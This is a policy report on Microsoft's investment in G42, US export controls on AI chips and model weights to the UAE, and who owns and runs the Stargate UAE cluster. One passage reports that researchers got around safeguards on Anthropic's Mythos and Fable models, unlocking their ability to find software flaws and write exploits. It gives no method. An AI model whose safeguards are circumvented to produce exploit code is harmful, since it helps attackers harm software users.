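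Microsoft might also prefer not to enforce the contract. It owns part of G42, sells it cloud services and depends on G42's subsidiary Khazna for data centers. A public fight with G42 would set Microsoft against the UAE's national security adviser and embarrass it in Washington, where it has vouched for the partnership. Settling small breaches quietly would be easier. Arbitration makes this possible because it is usually confidential, so other developers might never hear of a breach that affected them.

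Microsoft is the only party described in published accounts as able to punish a breach. Each company also gives security assurances to its own government. G42 gives its assurances to the UAE, whose national security adviser is G42's chairman. The American government receives Microsoft's assurances, but it has no publicly described right to take G42 to arbitration or to make Microsoft do so.

Washington's power over G42 has come mostly from outside the contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 made a secret deal about its Chinese business in 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and faced possible punishment if it did not comply. Although BIS owned no shares in G42, it could have cut the company off from American chips altogether, which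 would have hurt it far more than most contractual penalties.

### What the board seat lets Microsoft see

Brad Smith still held Microsoft's seat on G42's board in September 2026. A director normally sees a company's budget, strategy, largest contracts and auditors' reports, and can question its executives. So Smith would have a good chance of learning early if G42 planned to buy a Chinese company, take on a large new partner or sell an important subsidiary.

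He would be much less likely to learn who had entered a server room on a given day. Boards do not usually read access logs or lists of cloud customers. G42's daily work is done by subsidiaries such as Core42 and Khazna, which have their own managers. An intelligence request would be even less likely to reach him, since Tahnoon could handle it without putting it on the board's agenda.

Smith's position also limits how he can use the information he gets. In most legal systems, directors owe loyalty to the company they serve, even when a shareholder chose them. He could not simply give G42's confidential papers to Microsoft's lawyers for use in an arbitration. If the two companies had a dispute, the other directors would probably ask him to leave the room while they discussed it.

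Microsoft's audit right and its staff in the UAE are more useful for detecting a breach than its seat on G42's board. In late 2025 it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the country, including nearly 100 engineers. They can monitor Microsoft's own servers directly. The board seat is more useful for preventing bad decisions by G42.

G42 may gain more American shareholders. In July 2026, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. New shareholders might ask for fuller accounts or more outside directors, but they might also be reluctant to publicize a breach because they would have money at stake in G42's success.

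### The objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected soon after the deal. In May 2024 he complained to Reuters that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. He also doubted that the safeguards could protect American technology from Chinese spies.

On July 10 McCaul and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser. They called the partnership an unprecedented transfer of sensitive technology without clear regulations or consultation with Congress (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers during the first phase but said the second would need much stronger safeguards.

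The two committee chairmen also asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China, and wanted to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research. Their request sensibly covered engineering knowledge as well as chips, because G42's engineers could learn a good deal from working beside Microsoft's even if no hardware was exported. But a letter from committee chairmen cannot compel the executive branch. Later that year the administration reportedly licensed advanced chips for a data center that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

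Congress was less hostile to the deal than the letter alone suggests. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) says the deal could be "very positive for America" but warns of a "backdoor" to China. The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024) reports that individual members were similarly divided. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the Commerce Department was not adequately safeguarding American technology. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, welcomed the deal because the UAE was choosing to align with the United States.

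Microsoft answered the complaint about consultation in its November 2025 post, writing that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement, and had changed the text in response to their suggestions. This is compatible with McCaul's complaint, since he was mainly criticizing the administration's silence, and he and Moolenaar mentioned "numerous productive conversations with Microsoft." But Microsoft did not say which suggestions it had adopted, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts, so they cannot tell whether the changes strengthened the terms or only clarified the wording.

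Almost all of these objections were about China. McCaul and Moolenaar did mention G42's work in surveillance, defense and biotechnology, but they wanted the intelligence agencies to assess how American technology might reach Beijing. None of the members publicly asked what would happen if the Emirati government wanted a model for itself. The known terms of the agreement are likewise fairly specific about Chinese customers but contain little about the Emirati state, which G42's chairman serves.

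### Microsoft's spending and models in the UAE

The partnership has grown well beyond the original $1.5 billion. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, mostly on data centers. The figures below are from Microsoft's November 2025 post.

| Spending | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed |
| AI and cloud data centers | More than $4.6 billion | More than $5.5 billion |
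| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | More than $1.2 billion | Almost $2.4 billion |
| Total | Just over $7.3 billion | More than $7.9 billion |

Much of this spending goes through G42's group. Nukta reported that Microsoft has been working with Khazna to add 200 megawatts of data center capacity by 2026. Microsoft can own the chips in such a building and employ the engineers who run them while Khazna controls the building.

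Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers as well as its own. It did not say which versions. Open-source weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but if OpenAI's and Anthropic's private models run on those chips, copies of their weights are in the UAE. There was no announcement that the second phase had begun. Microsoft can run a model in its own data center without giving G42 a copy, so it may not regard doing so as the kind of transfer it discussed in 2024.

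OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to the IGAA. If someone stole one of their models from a Khazna building, the developer would probably have to rely on Microsoft to bring a claim against G42, or bring its own claim against Microsoft under whatever contract the two have. Any penalty would go to Microsoft first. The developer would have more to lose than Microsoft, but less control over how hard anyone pursues G42.

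The data centers also hold a growing amount of information about people in the UAE. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that 59.4% of the population used generative AI, the highest share of any country. Many of them use other companies' services, but the figure gives some idea of how much a security service could learn from their questions.

In September 2026 Microsoft announced a larger regional plan to spend more than $10 billion by 2030 in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. The spending falls under a new framework with the four countries, according to Combs (2026) in *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*. *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (TradeArabia, 2026) reports that the sum includes operating costs as well as construction. Microsoft also plans to invest more than $400 million in undersea and overland cables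 across the Middle East.

Part of the plan is a response to the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Attacks during the war hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and the extra cables would give the region backup connections. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) reported that Smith told Reuters Microsoft was keeping all its earlier Gulf investments and adding to them.

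Smith would not divide the $10 billion by country, partly for security reasons. Much of it was probably already planned for the UAE. If Microsoft spreads the $7.9 billion in its earlier plan evenly over four years, about $6 billion remained unspent when it announced the Gulf plan. On that estimate, the UAE would receive more than half of the $10 billion.

Microsoft is also working with the state-backed AI companies Humain in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar, but it does not plan to buy shares in either, so G42 is still the only one of the three in which it has both a stake and a board seat. As Microsoft invests more in Emirati data centers, G42 has more reason to keep it as a partner, but Microsoft also risks more by taking G42 to arbitration.

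## What do United States export rules allow into the UAE?

The United States has given up much of its control over advanced chips, which has been its main leverage over G42. Since July 2026, G42, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies have been able to bring AI chips into the UAE without a license, in any quantity. G42's exemption ends on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department extends it. American developers may also put their model weights in the UAE, because the US government does not enforce its one general rule on model weights.

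### How an export license works

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for products that have both civilian and military uses. Whether a chip needs a license depends on how powerful it is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

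The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States. A company in Abu Dhabi may also need a license to send a controlled chip on to China or sell it to another company in the city. Companies that break the rules risk fines and prosecution, and BIS can cut off a foreign buyer's access to American technology.

BIS can also attach conditions to a license, such as requiring the data center's operator to keep certain people out, check its customers and report to BIS. A buyer has a strong reason to comply, because chips go out of date within a few years and it will need another license to replace them.

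These conditions matter most for cloud computing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated the use of cloud software from abroad as outside export controls. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access. Without it, BIS can stop a Chinese company from importing a chip but has little basis for stopping the company from renting the same chip in Abu Dhabi. A license can prevent such rentals by forbidding the chip's owner to accept Chinese customers.

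### The 2024 license and the diffusion rule

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that the United States extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries a year later because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries.

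In September 2024 the Commerce Department licensed chips for a data center that Microsoft operates in the UAE. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* describes the conditions. Microsoft had to deny access to personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and to anyone on the Entity List. The ban covered Chinese officials, employees of any organization headquartered in China, and people physically in China, so it probably applied to remote access as well as visits. Microsoft also had to keep out people under Treasury sanctions and could not let people from the embargoed countries train models on the chips.

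The UAE is not under an American arms embargo, so none of these conditions applied to Emirati officials in general. Microsoft could have let an Emirati intelligence officer into the server room without breaching them. The license may have had other terms, but the known ones protected the chips from China and did little to protect them from the UAE government.

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the broader AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers, with almost unlimited chips for close allies and none for countries such as China and Russia. The UAE was in the middle tier, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that countries in the UAE's position faced strict limits on how many chips they could get and conditions on how they used them.

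Companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Officials promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The 2023 restrictions still required companies to get licenses to send chips to the UAE.

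### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE announced an agreement on AI during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises a one-gigawatt data center as the first part of a five-gigawatt campus, which must meet "robust US security standards." The governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

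The published framework does not give a number of chips, so the figures come from people who described the negotiations to reporters. Hawkins and colleagues reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027, with a fifth set aside for G42. That would be 1.5 million chips over three years, including 300,000 for G42. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the arrangement might last until 2030, which would double both totals.

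This was a large increase on earlier plans. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that officials had considered about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country, as many as G42 alone would receive under the new plan. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that G42 would receive the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, over the life of the deal. They said this was around four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed, which implies a limit for G42 of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 H100s.

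For American developers, the most useful part of the plan was the four-fifths share for American companies. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. In the Commerce Department's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. According to the release, the campus's computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. An American operator hires the engineers who control the servers, and American courts can punish it if it breaks the rules. However, G42 is building the campus, so American operators would still depend on a state-linked partner for their buildings.

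Some American officials thought the agreement lacked detailed security conditions, according to The Star. Representative John Moolenaar asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any more such agreements went ahead.

### How many chips the United States licensed

Microsoft received its licenses before G42. It said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in newer GB300 chips. That brought the total to 81,900, almost four times what Microsoft had before. Microsoft said the new licenses came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but did not describe them.

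In October 2025 the US government approved chips for Oracle and other American companies in the UAE, but not for G42. G42 then told Semafor that its "gold-standard" security made it a safe owner of the most advanced chips (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). The following month the government approved chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limited G42 to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s and required it to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not publish. G42 (2025) said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of controls it designed to satisfy American export conditions.

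| Approval | Recipient | Quantity | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | For the September 2024 license, limits on access and model training |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Safeguards not published |
| October 2025 | Oracle and other American companies | Not published | Not published |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Security and reporting requirements, not published |

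Microsoft counts chips in A100s and the Commerce Department counts them in GB300s, and neither gives a conversion rate. G42's 35,000 chips would provide more computing power than all the chips Microsoft had licenses for if one GB300 did the work of more than 2.3 A100s. It almost certainly does, since the H100, which Nvidia released between the two, is already about three times as fast as the A100 at a kind of arithmetic common in AI training.

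One approval therefore allowed G42 more computing power than Microsoft had received in all of its approvals combined. The American companies together may still be allowed more than G42, because the licenses held by Oracle and the others could be very large.

G42's allowance was still small compared with its plans, at about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had hoped for. Just Security estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, so at that rate a one-gigawatt cluster would need about 350,000. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, when the rules changed.

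### What changed in July 2026

BIS announced the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Its main stated reasons were that the UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States and that it had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centers. Critics have suggested that political favor also played a part.

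BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which products companies can send there without a license. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule that took effect on July 10 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later, moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to Country Group A:5. Groups D:3 and D:4 are for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while A:5 includes many of America's allies.

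This move alone would have ended the license requirement for chips throughout the UAE, because BIS had been enforcing it there based on the country's place in D:4. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients on a new list, supplement no. 8. The company or agency that finally receives the chips must be on the list, and so must every end user. A start-up in Dubai therefore still needs a license. So does the telecommunications company e&, because the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations.

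| Recipients in supplement no. 8 | Advanced chips | Other sensitive products | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | No license | Eligible for STA | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology LLC | No license | Not eligible for STA | April 6, 2027 |
| Core42 | No license | Not eligible for STA | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible for STA | None |

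Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is an exception that lets approved recipients obtain some military items, satellites and other sensitive products without individual licenses. Recipients still have to meet conditions on paperwork and on how they use the products.

The exemption for government agencies is the most important part of the rule for a developer worried about the host state. Emirati agencies can now openly buy the chips they would need to run a stolen model, which probably makes stolen weights more useful to them. The exemption probably also makes the government less likely to take over a developer's chips, since it can buy its own.

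The rule also sets no limit on quantity, and it does not reserve four-fifths of the chips for American companies. If G42 had the money and electricity and could get the chips, it could import more than all the American companies combined. The two governments may still have a private understanding about the split, but an exporter who ignored that understanding would not break this rule.

Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centers, is not on the list. BIS approved the American companies and their subsidiaries, but for G42 it named only G42 itself, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna would probably need a license to receive advanced chips for its own use. It can probably still house chips for Microsoft or another approved company, because BIS looks at who receives and uses the chips rather than who owns the building. Anthropic is not on the list either, so it would need a license or its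 own approval to install chips in the UAE, although it could run its models on a listed cloud company's chips.

MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, received a smaller benefit. BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" license applications for chips and servers that involve MGX. Morgan Lewis points out that each transaction still needs a review, so this is not an exemption.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review license applications, has no stated role. This could matter for G42, because Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Defense Department officials doubted the company would fully separate from China.

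### G42's deadline to become an American company

In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there, or selling most of the shares to Americans. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised such a sale.

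The rule's binding text ends both approvals on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention becoming an American company. G42 would therefore need BIS to act to keep its approval even if Americans had bought the company by then, and BIS could extend the approval without such a sale.

G42 has begun looking for a solution. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and no sale had become public by early December. Since the Commerce Department has 30 days to answer an application, G42 would be wise to apply by early March if it cannot complete a sale.

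How much a sale would reduce Tahnoon's control depends on its terms. If G42 only registered a holding company in Delaware, he could remain chairman and keep the same managers in Abu Dhabi. If American investors held a majority of the votes, they could replace the board, and American authorities would have more power over the company. This would weaken G42's link to the UAE government. But its data centers in the UAE would still have many local employees and Emirati police outside, and some of the American buyers might depend on Emirati investment.

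If the approval lapses, G42 will again need licenses for new chips, and BIS will be able to attach conditions to those licenses. The deadline therefore preserves some of the leverage that Washington gave up in July. It also gives G42 a reason to comply with export rules until then, because BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when deciding whether to grant approval.

### Which security conditions survive without a license

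The licenses limited the number of chips, barred certain people from accessing them and required reports to BIS. Approved recipients can now buy new chips without these conditions. The older chips are probably free of them too, because US export regulations generally release companies from a license's conditions once the products no longer need one. Microsoft and G42 may continue the same practices under their own contract or policies, but BIS can no longer enforce them as license conditions.

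BIS states that being on the list "does not overcome" its restrictions on particular uses and users. An exporter still needs a license if it knows, for example, that the chips will help make weapons of mass destruction or serve Chinese military intelligence, and companies on the Entity List remain off limits. Morgan Lewis adds that companies may not deal in products that they know have been or will be part of a violation. Here, "know" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs.

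The restrictions on moving chips also remain, so G42 cannot send them to China or sell them to an unapproved company in Dubai without a license. A Chinese company cannot avoid this by opening an Emirati subsidiary, because BIS also looks at where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS keeps export control staff in the UAE who work with local authorities to detect diversion.

These rules are much better at stopping a Chinese company from owning chips than from renting them. If a Chinese developer rents computing power from G42 to train a commercial chatbot, BIS may struggle to identify a violation. The 2024 license would have prohibited the same arrangement at the Microsoft site. Microsoft's contract with G42 still bans such training that involves Microsoft's technology, but chips that G42 now buys directly from Nvidia may fall outside that contract.

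The surviving rules offer even less protection against the Emirati state. They do not require a data center's operator to keep Emirati officials away from its servers, screen its Emirati staff or report an Emirati government request for data. The known license conditions did not require these measures either. The unpublished requirements for G42's chips may have required more, in which case developers lost that protection in July as well.

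### Export controls on model weights

Export controls on chips do not stop a developer from sending a model's weights to Abu Dhabi over the internet. In 2024 the United States had no specific rule against this, and the informal approval planned for the second phase of the Microsoft deal was not based on export law.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 introduced the first general control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 calculations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the government decided not to enforce the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown still described this as a non-enforcement policy in June 2026, so the administration could perhaps revive the control faster than it could write a new one.

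The government then tried a different method. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent a letter to a single company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its advanced Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to public reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround gave users access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

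Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 the Commerce Department ended the order completely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

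Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. The Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, which conflicts with BIS's earlier advice about cloud software. The department also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the department withdrew it, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

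The episode matters for the UAE because Microsoft said in 2025 that it was using its chips there to offer Anthropic's models. For 18 days, Anthropic would have needed a license to send the weights of Mythos or Fable to an Emirati data center, or even to let an Emirati customer use the models from abroad. The government imposed this requirement with one letter and removed it as easily, so a developer that puts its models in Abu Dhabi could face a similar order at short notice.

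With that order gone and the diffusion rule unenforced, an American developer may generally place its weights in the UAE today without a license, whether G42 or Microsoft runs the data center. Just Security likewise concluded that G42 can host frontier models on Emirati territory. The restrictions on military and intelligence uses still apply, and BIS could have sent another developer a letter that has not become public. A developer's contracts may also forbid it from placing weights there.

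Just Security warned that the July rule may make model weights harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government now has less information about Gulf data centers and less authority over them. When chips needed licenses, BIS could ask how their owner would secure the data center before any model arrived there. Now a developer can send its most advanced model to a listed company's data center in Abu Dhabi without BIS reviewing either the chips or the transfer.

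## What is Stargate UAE, and who would own, run and use it?

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi, mainly for OpenAI. G42 is providing the buildings and probably the chips, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will run the cluster. The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. OpenAI's models would then be in buildings that Sheikh Tahnoon's companies control, possibly on chips those companies also own. Plans for the rest of the site are less certain because Iranian attacks have led Emirati officials to reconsider the design.

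### The plan announced in May 2025

A week after the two governments unveiled the five-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that would be part of the campus. The companies were G42, OpenAI, Oracle, the chip designer Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The name comes from Stargate, a venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank started to build AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the cluster the first Stargate project abroad. The project was also the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments that want their own AI capacity.

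The project is very large for the UAE. S&P Global (2025) counted 25 Khazna data centers with a combined operating capacity of just over 360 megawatts, so Stargate UAE would be almost three times as big as everything Khazna was running at the time. The whole campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Commerce Department said that nuclear, solar and gas plants would power the campus, and that American cloud companies could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles.

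The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, and OpenAI said the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In its announcement, OpenAI promised only that people across the country would be able to use its technology. It did not mention a price, though some press reports took the announcement to mean that every resident would get a free, enhanced version.

### Who controls each layer

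A different company can own or run each layer of a data center. The partners have confirmed some of the roles at Stargate UAE, but others are estimated or inferred.

| Layer | Owner | Who runs it | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power supply | Probably the emirate and state-controlled companies | Probably state-controlled companies | Inferred |
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Probably Khazna | G42 confirmed the construction and funding; the rest is inferred |
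| Chips | Probably G42, perhaps partly Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | Ownership is an outside estimate |
| Computing cluster | See chips | OpenAI and Oracle | Confirmed, but not how they divide the work |
| Network and security equipment | Unclear | Probably OpenAI and Oracle | Cisco's role as supplier is confirmed |
| Use of the computing power | Not applicable | OpenAI, and its customers through it | Confirmed in outline |

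Khazna is developing the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 said it would pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, citing the Wall Street Journal. If Khazna acts as a landlord here, as it usually does, its staff will look after the power and cooling equipment and probably the entrances, even though Americans run the servers.

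It is less clear who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, says in its profile *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 is the likely owner and OpenAI the user. Judging by the export licenses, there could also be a second owner. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* links Stargate UAE to licenses that appear to be the ones Oracle and other American companies received in October 2025. But the Emirati ambassador in Washington has said that the November approval, which went to G42, was also meant for the campus.

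The number of chips also suggests that G42 did not plan to supply them all under its first license. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that 200 megawatts could power about 1,400 of Nvidia's GB300 server racks, which hold 72 chips each, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is about 100,000 chips, nearly three times the 35,000 that G42 could import under its 2025 approval. Either Oracle would bring in the rest or G42 expected more licenses, though for now it no longer needs them.

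The companies' joint announcement, published on the Emirati president's website as *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), names OpenAI and Oracle as the operators and Cisco as the supplier of network and security equipment. OpenAI and Oracle may divide the roles as they do at Stargate's first American site, in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs the hardware and OpenAI uses it. Whoever administers the network equipment decides which machines can connect to each other, and can see how much data leaves the building. Supplying the equipment would not by itself give Cisco that control.

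It is only partly clear who is paying for Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. G42 is paying for the buildings, but chips normally cost more than the buildings, and whoever finances them will have strong influence over what happens to them. OpenAI lists SoftBank as a partner without explaining what SoftBank will do. OpenAI has also taken Emirati money, so G42's group may become both its landlord and its investor.

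OpenAI is the only confirmed direct user, but the Emirati state is likely to be among its biggest local customers. OpenAI says the partnership will help the UAE use OpenAI's tools in government, energy and health care. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

The other four gigawatts of the campus had no confirmed tenants yet in October 2025. A G42 executive told Reuters that the company was in "deep discussions" with other large American cloud companies (Maccioni, 2025). According to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), Google and Microsoft were among the companies in the talks.

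### How this compares with Microsoft's position

Microsoft opened its first data centers in the UAE in 2019, five years before it invested in G42. It now relies heavily on Khazna, whose 200-megawatt expansion for Microsoft is due to start opening before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. Renting space in the UAE is normal for an American cloud company. Amazon also leased buildings when it launched cloud services there in 2022, according to S&P Global.

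So Microsoft and OpenAI have much the same landlord, and the main difference is probably who owns the chips. Microsoft imported chips for its own data centers, so if it fell out with G42, it could in principle switch off its servers and take them elsewhere. OpenAI could delete its models from chips that belonged to G42, but G42 would keep the chips and could use them for something else. OpenAI would lose a lot of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, roughly nine times what Microsoft had licenses for in November 2025.

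OpenAI is one of the operators of Stargate UAE, so it can have its own staff watch for suspicious activity there. Developers such as Anthropic that reach Emirati customers through Microsoft don't have this advantage. Microsoft runs the servers on which it offers their models, so they have to rely on Microsoft to notice an intruder. How much OpenAI's staff would see at Stargate UAE depends on how OpenAI divides the work with Oracle.

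It is not publicly clear who would hold the keys at either company's sites. Khazna probably controls at least some of the physical keys, because a landlord has to reach the power and cooling equipment. Microsoft's cloud normally manages the encryption keys, which unlock stored data, unless a customer chooses to hold its own. Microsoft's published plans for the Emirati expansion leave unclear who will hold these keys for government customers. For Stargate UAE, the safest arrangement would be for OpenAI to hold the keys to its model weights outside the country and release them only to servers it has checked. OpenAI's launch announcement describes no arrangement for keys.

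OpenAI's contracts probably differ from Microsoft's too. OpenAI is not known to have an assurance agreement or a board seat like Microsoft's, and would have to rely on the terms of its own contracts with G42 and Oracle.

### Running models or training them

Training a model and running it put different secrets at risk. To run a model (inference), a developer needs only a copy of the finished weights on site, usually for a model the public can already use through an app. To train one, the developer also needs the training software and data there, and regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. A thief at a training site might therefore get a model months before its release, perhaps before the developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and might also learn how to make the next one.

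Most of the public evidence suggests that Stargate UAE is mainly for running models. In their joint announcement, the companies promise "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers for users in the region. The Commerce Department described the campus as a base for "latency-friendly services". Being close to users makes a service faster but doesn't help with training, which a developer can do anywhere with enough chips and power.

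But the announcements do not rule out training. A one-gigawatt cluster would be large enough to train very advanced models, and OpenAI describes Stargate as its vision for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world." Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), industry analysts with no role in running the site, forecast in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the wider campus would serve both purposes.

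The difference between training and inference has also become less sharp. In a growing part of training, a model attempts a huge number of problems and learns from its successes. Making those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so OpenAI could do it on chips in Abu Dhabi when local demand was low. To do so, it would have to send an unreleased model's weights there.

Even if OpenAI uses Abu Dhabi only to run models, it can choose which ones. A message takes about a fifth of a second to travel from the UAE to the eastern United States and back, which hardly matters when a model spends many seconds on an answer. OpenAI could therefore keep its most valuable model in America and still offer it to Emirati customers, while running smaller models locally. But that would leave much of a gigawatt of scarce computing power unavailable to its best model. Given the size of the cluster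 and Ellison's promise of the world's most advanced models, OpenAI will probably want to run its leading models there eventually.

OpenAI said little about security when it launched the project. In its announcement, it promised to help allies gain access to AI "responsibly and securely" and said it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government. It did not mention model weights, say whether it would train models on the site, or describe any specific protection. The Commerce Department's release was a little more specific about customer checks and measures to stop chips from being diverted. Like the known license conditions, those measures guard against China rather than the Emirati state.

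### Construction and the first chips

Work on the first two buildings began quickly. Satellite images that Epoch AI examined show workers clearing the land in June 2025 and both buildings partly complete by mid-November, with no clear sign of any others. Around then, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the G42 director who runs Mubadala, said that more than 5,000 people were working on the site. He expected the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

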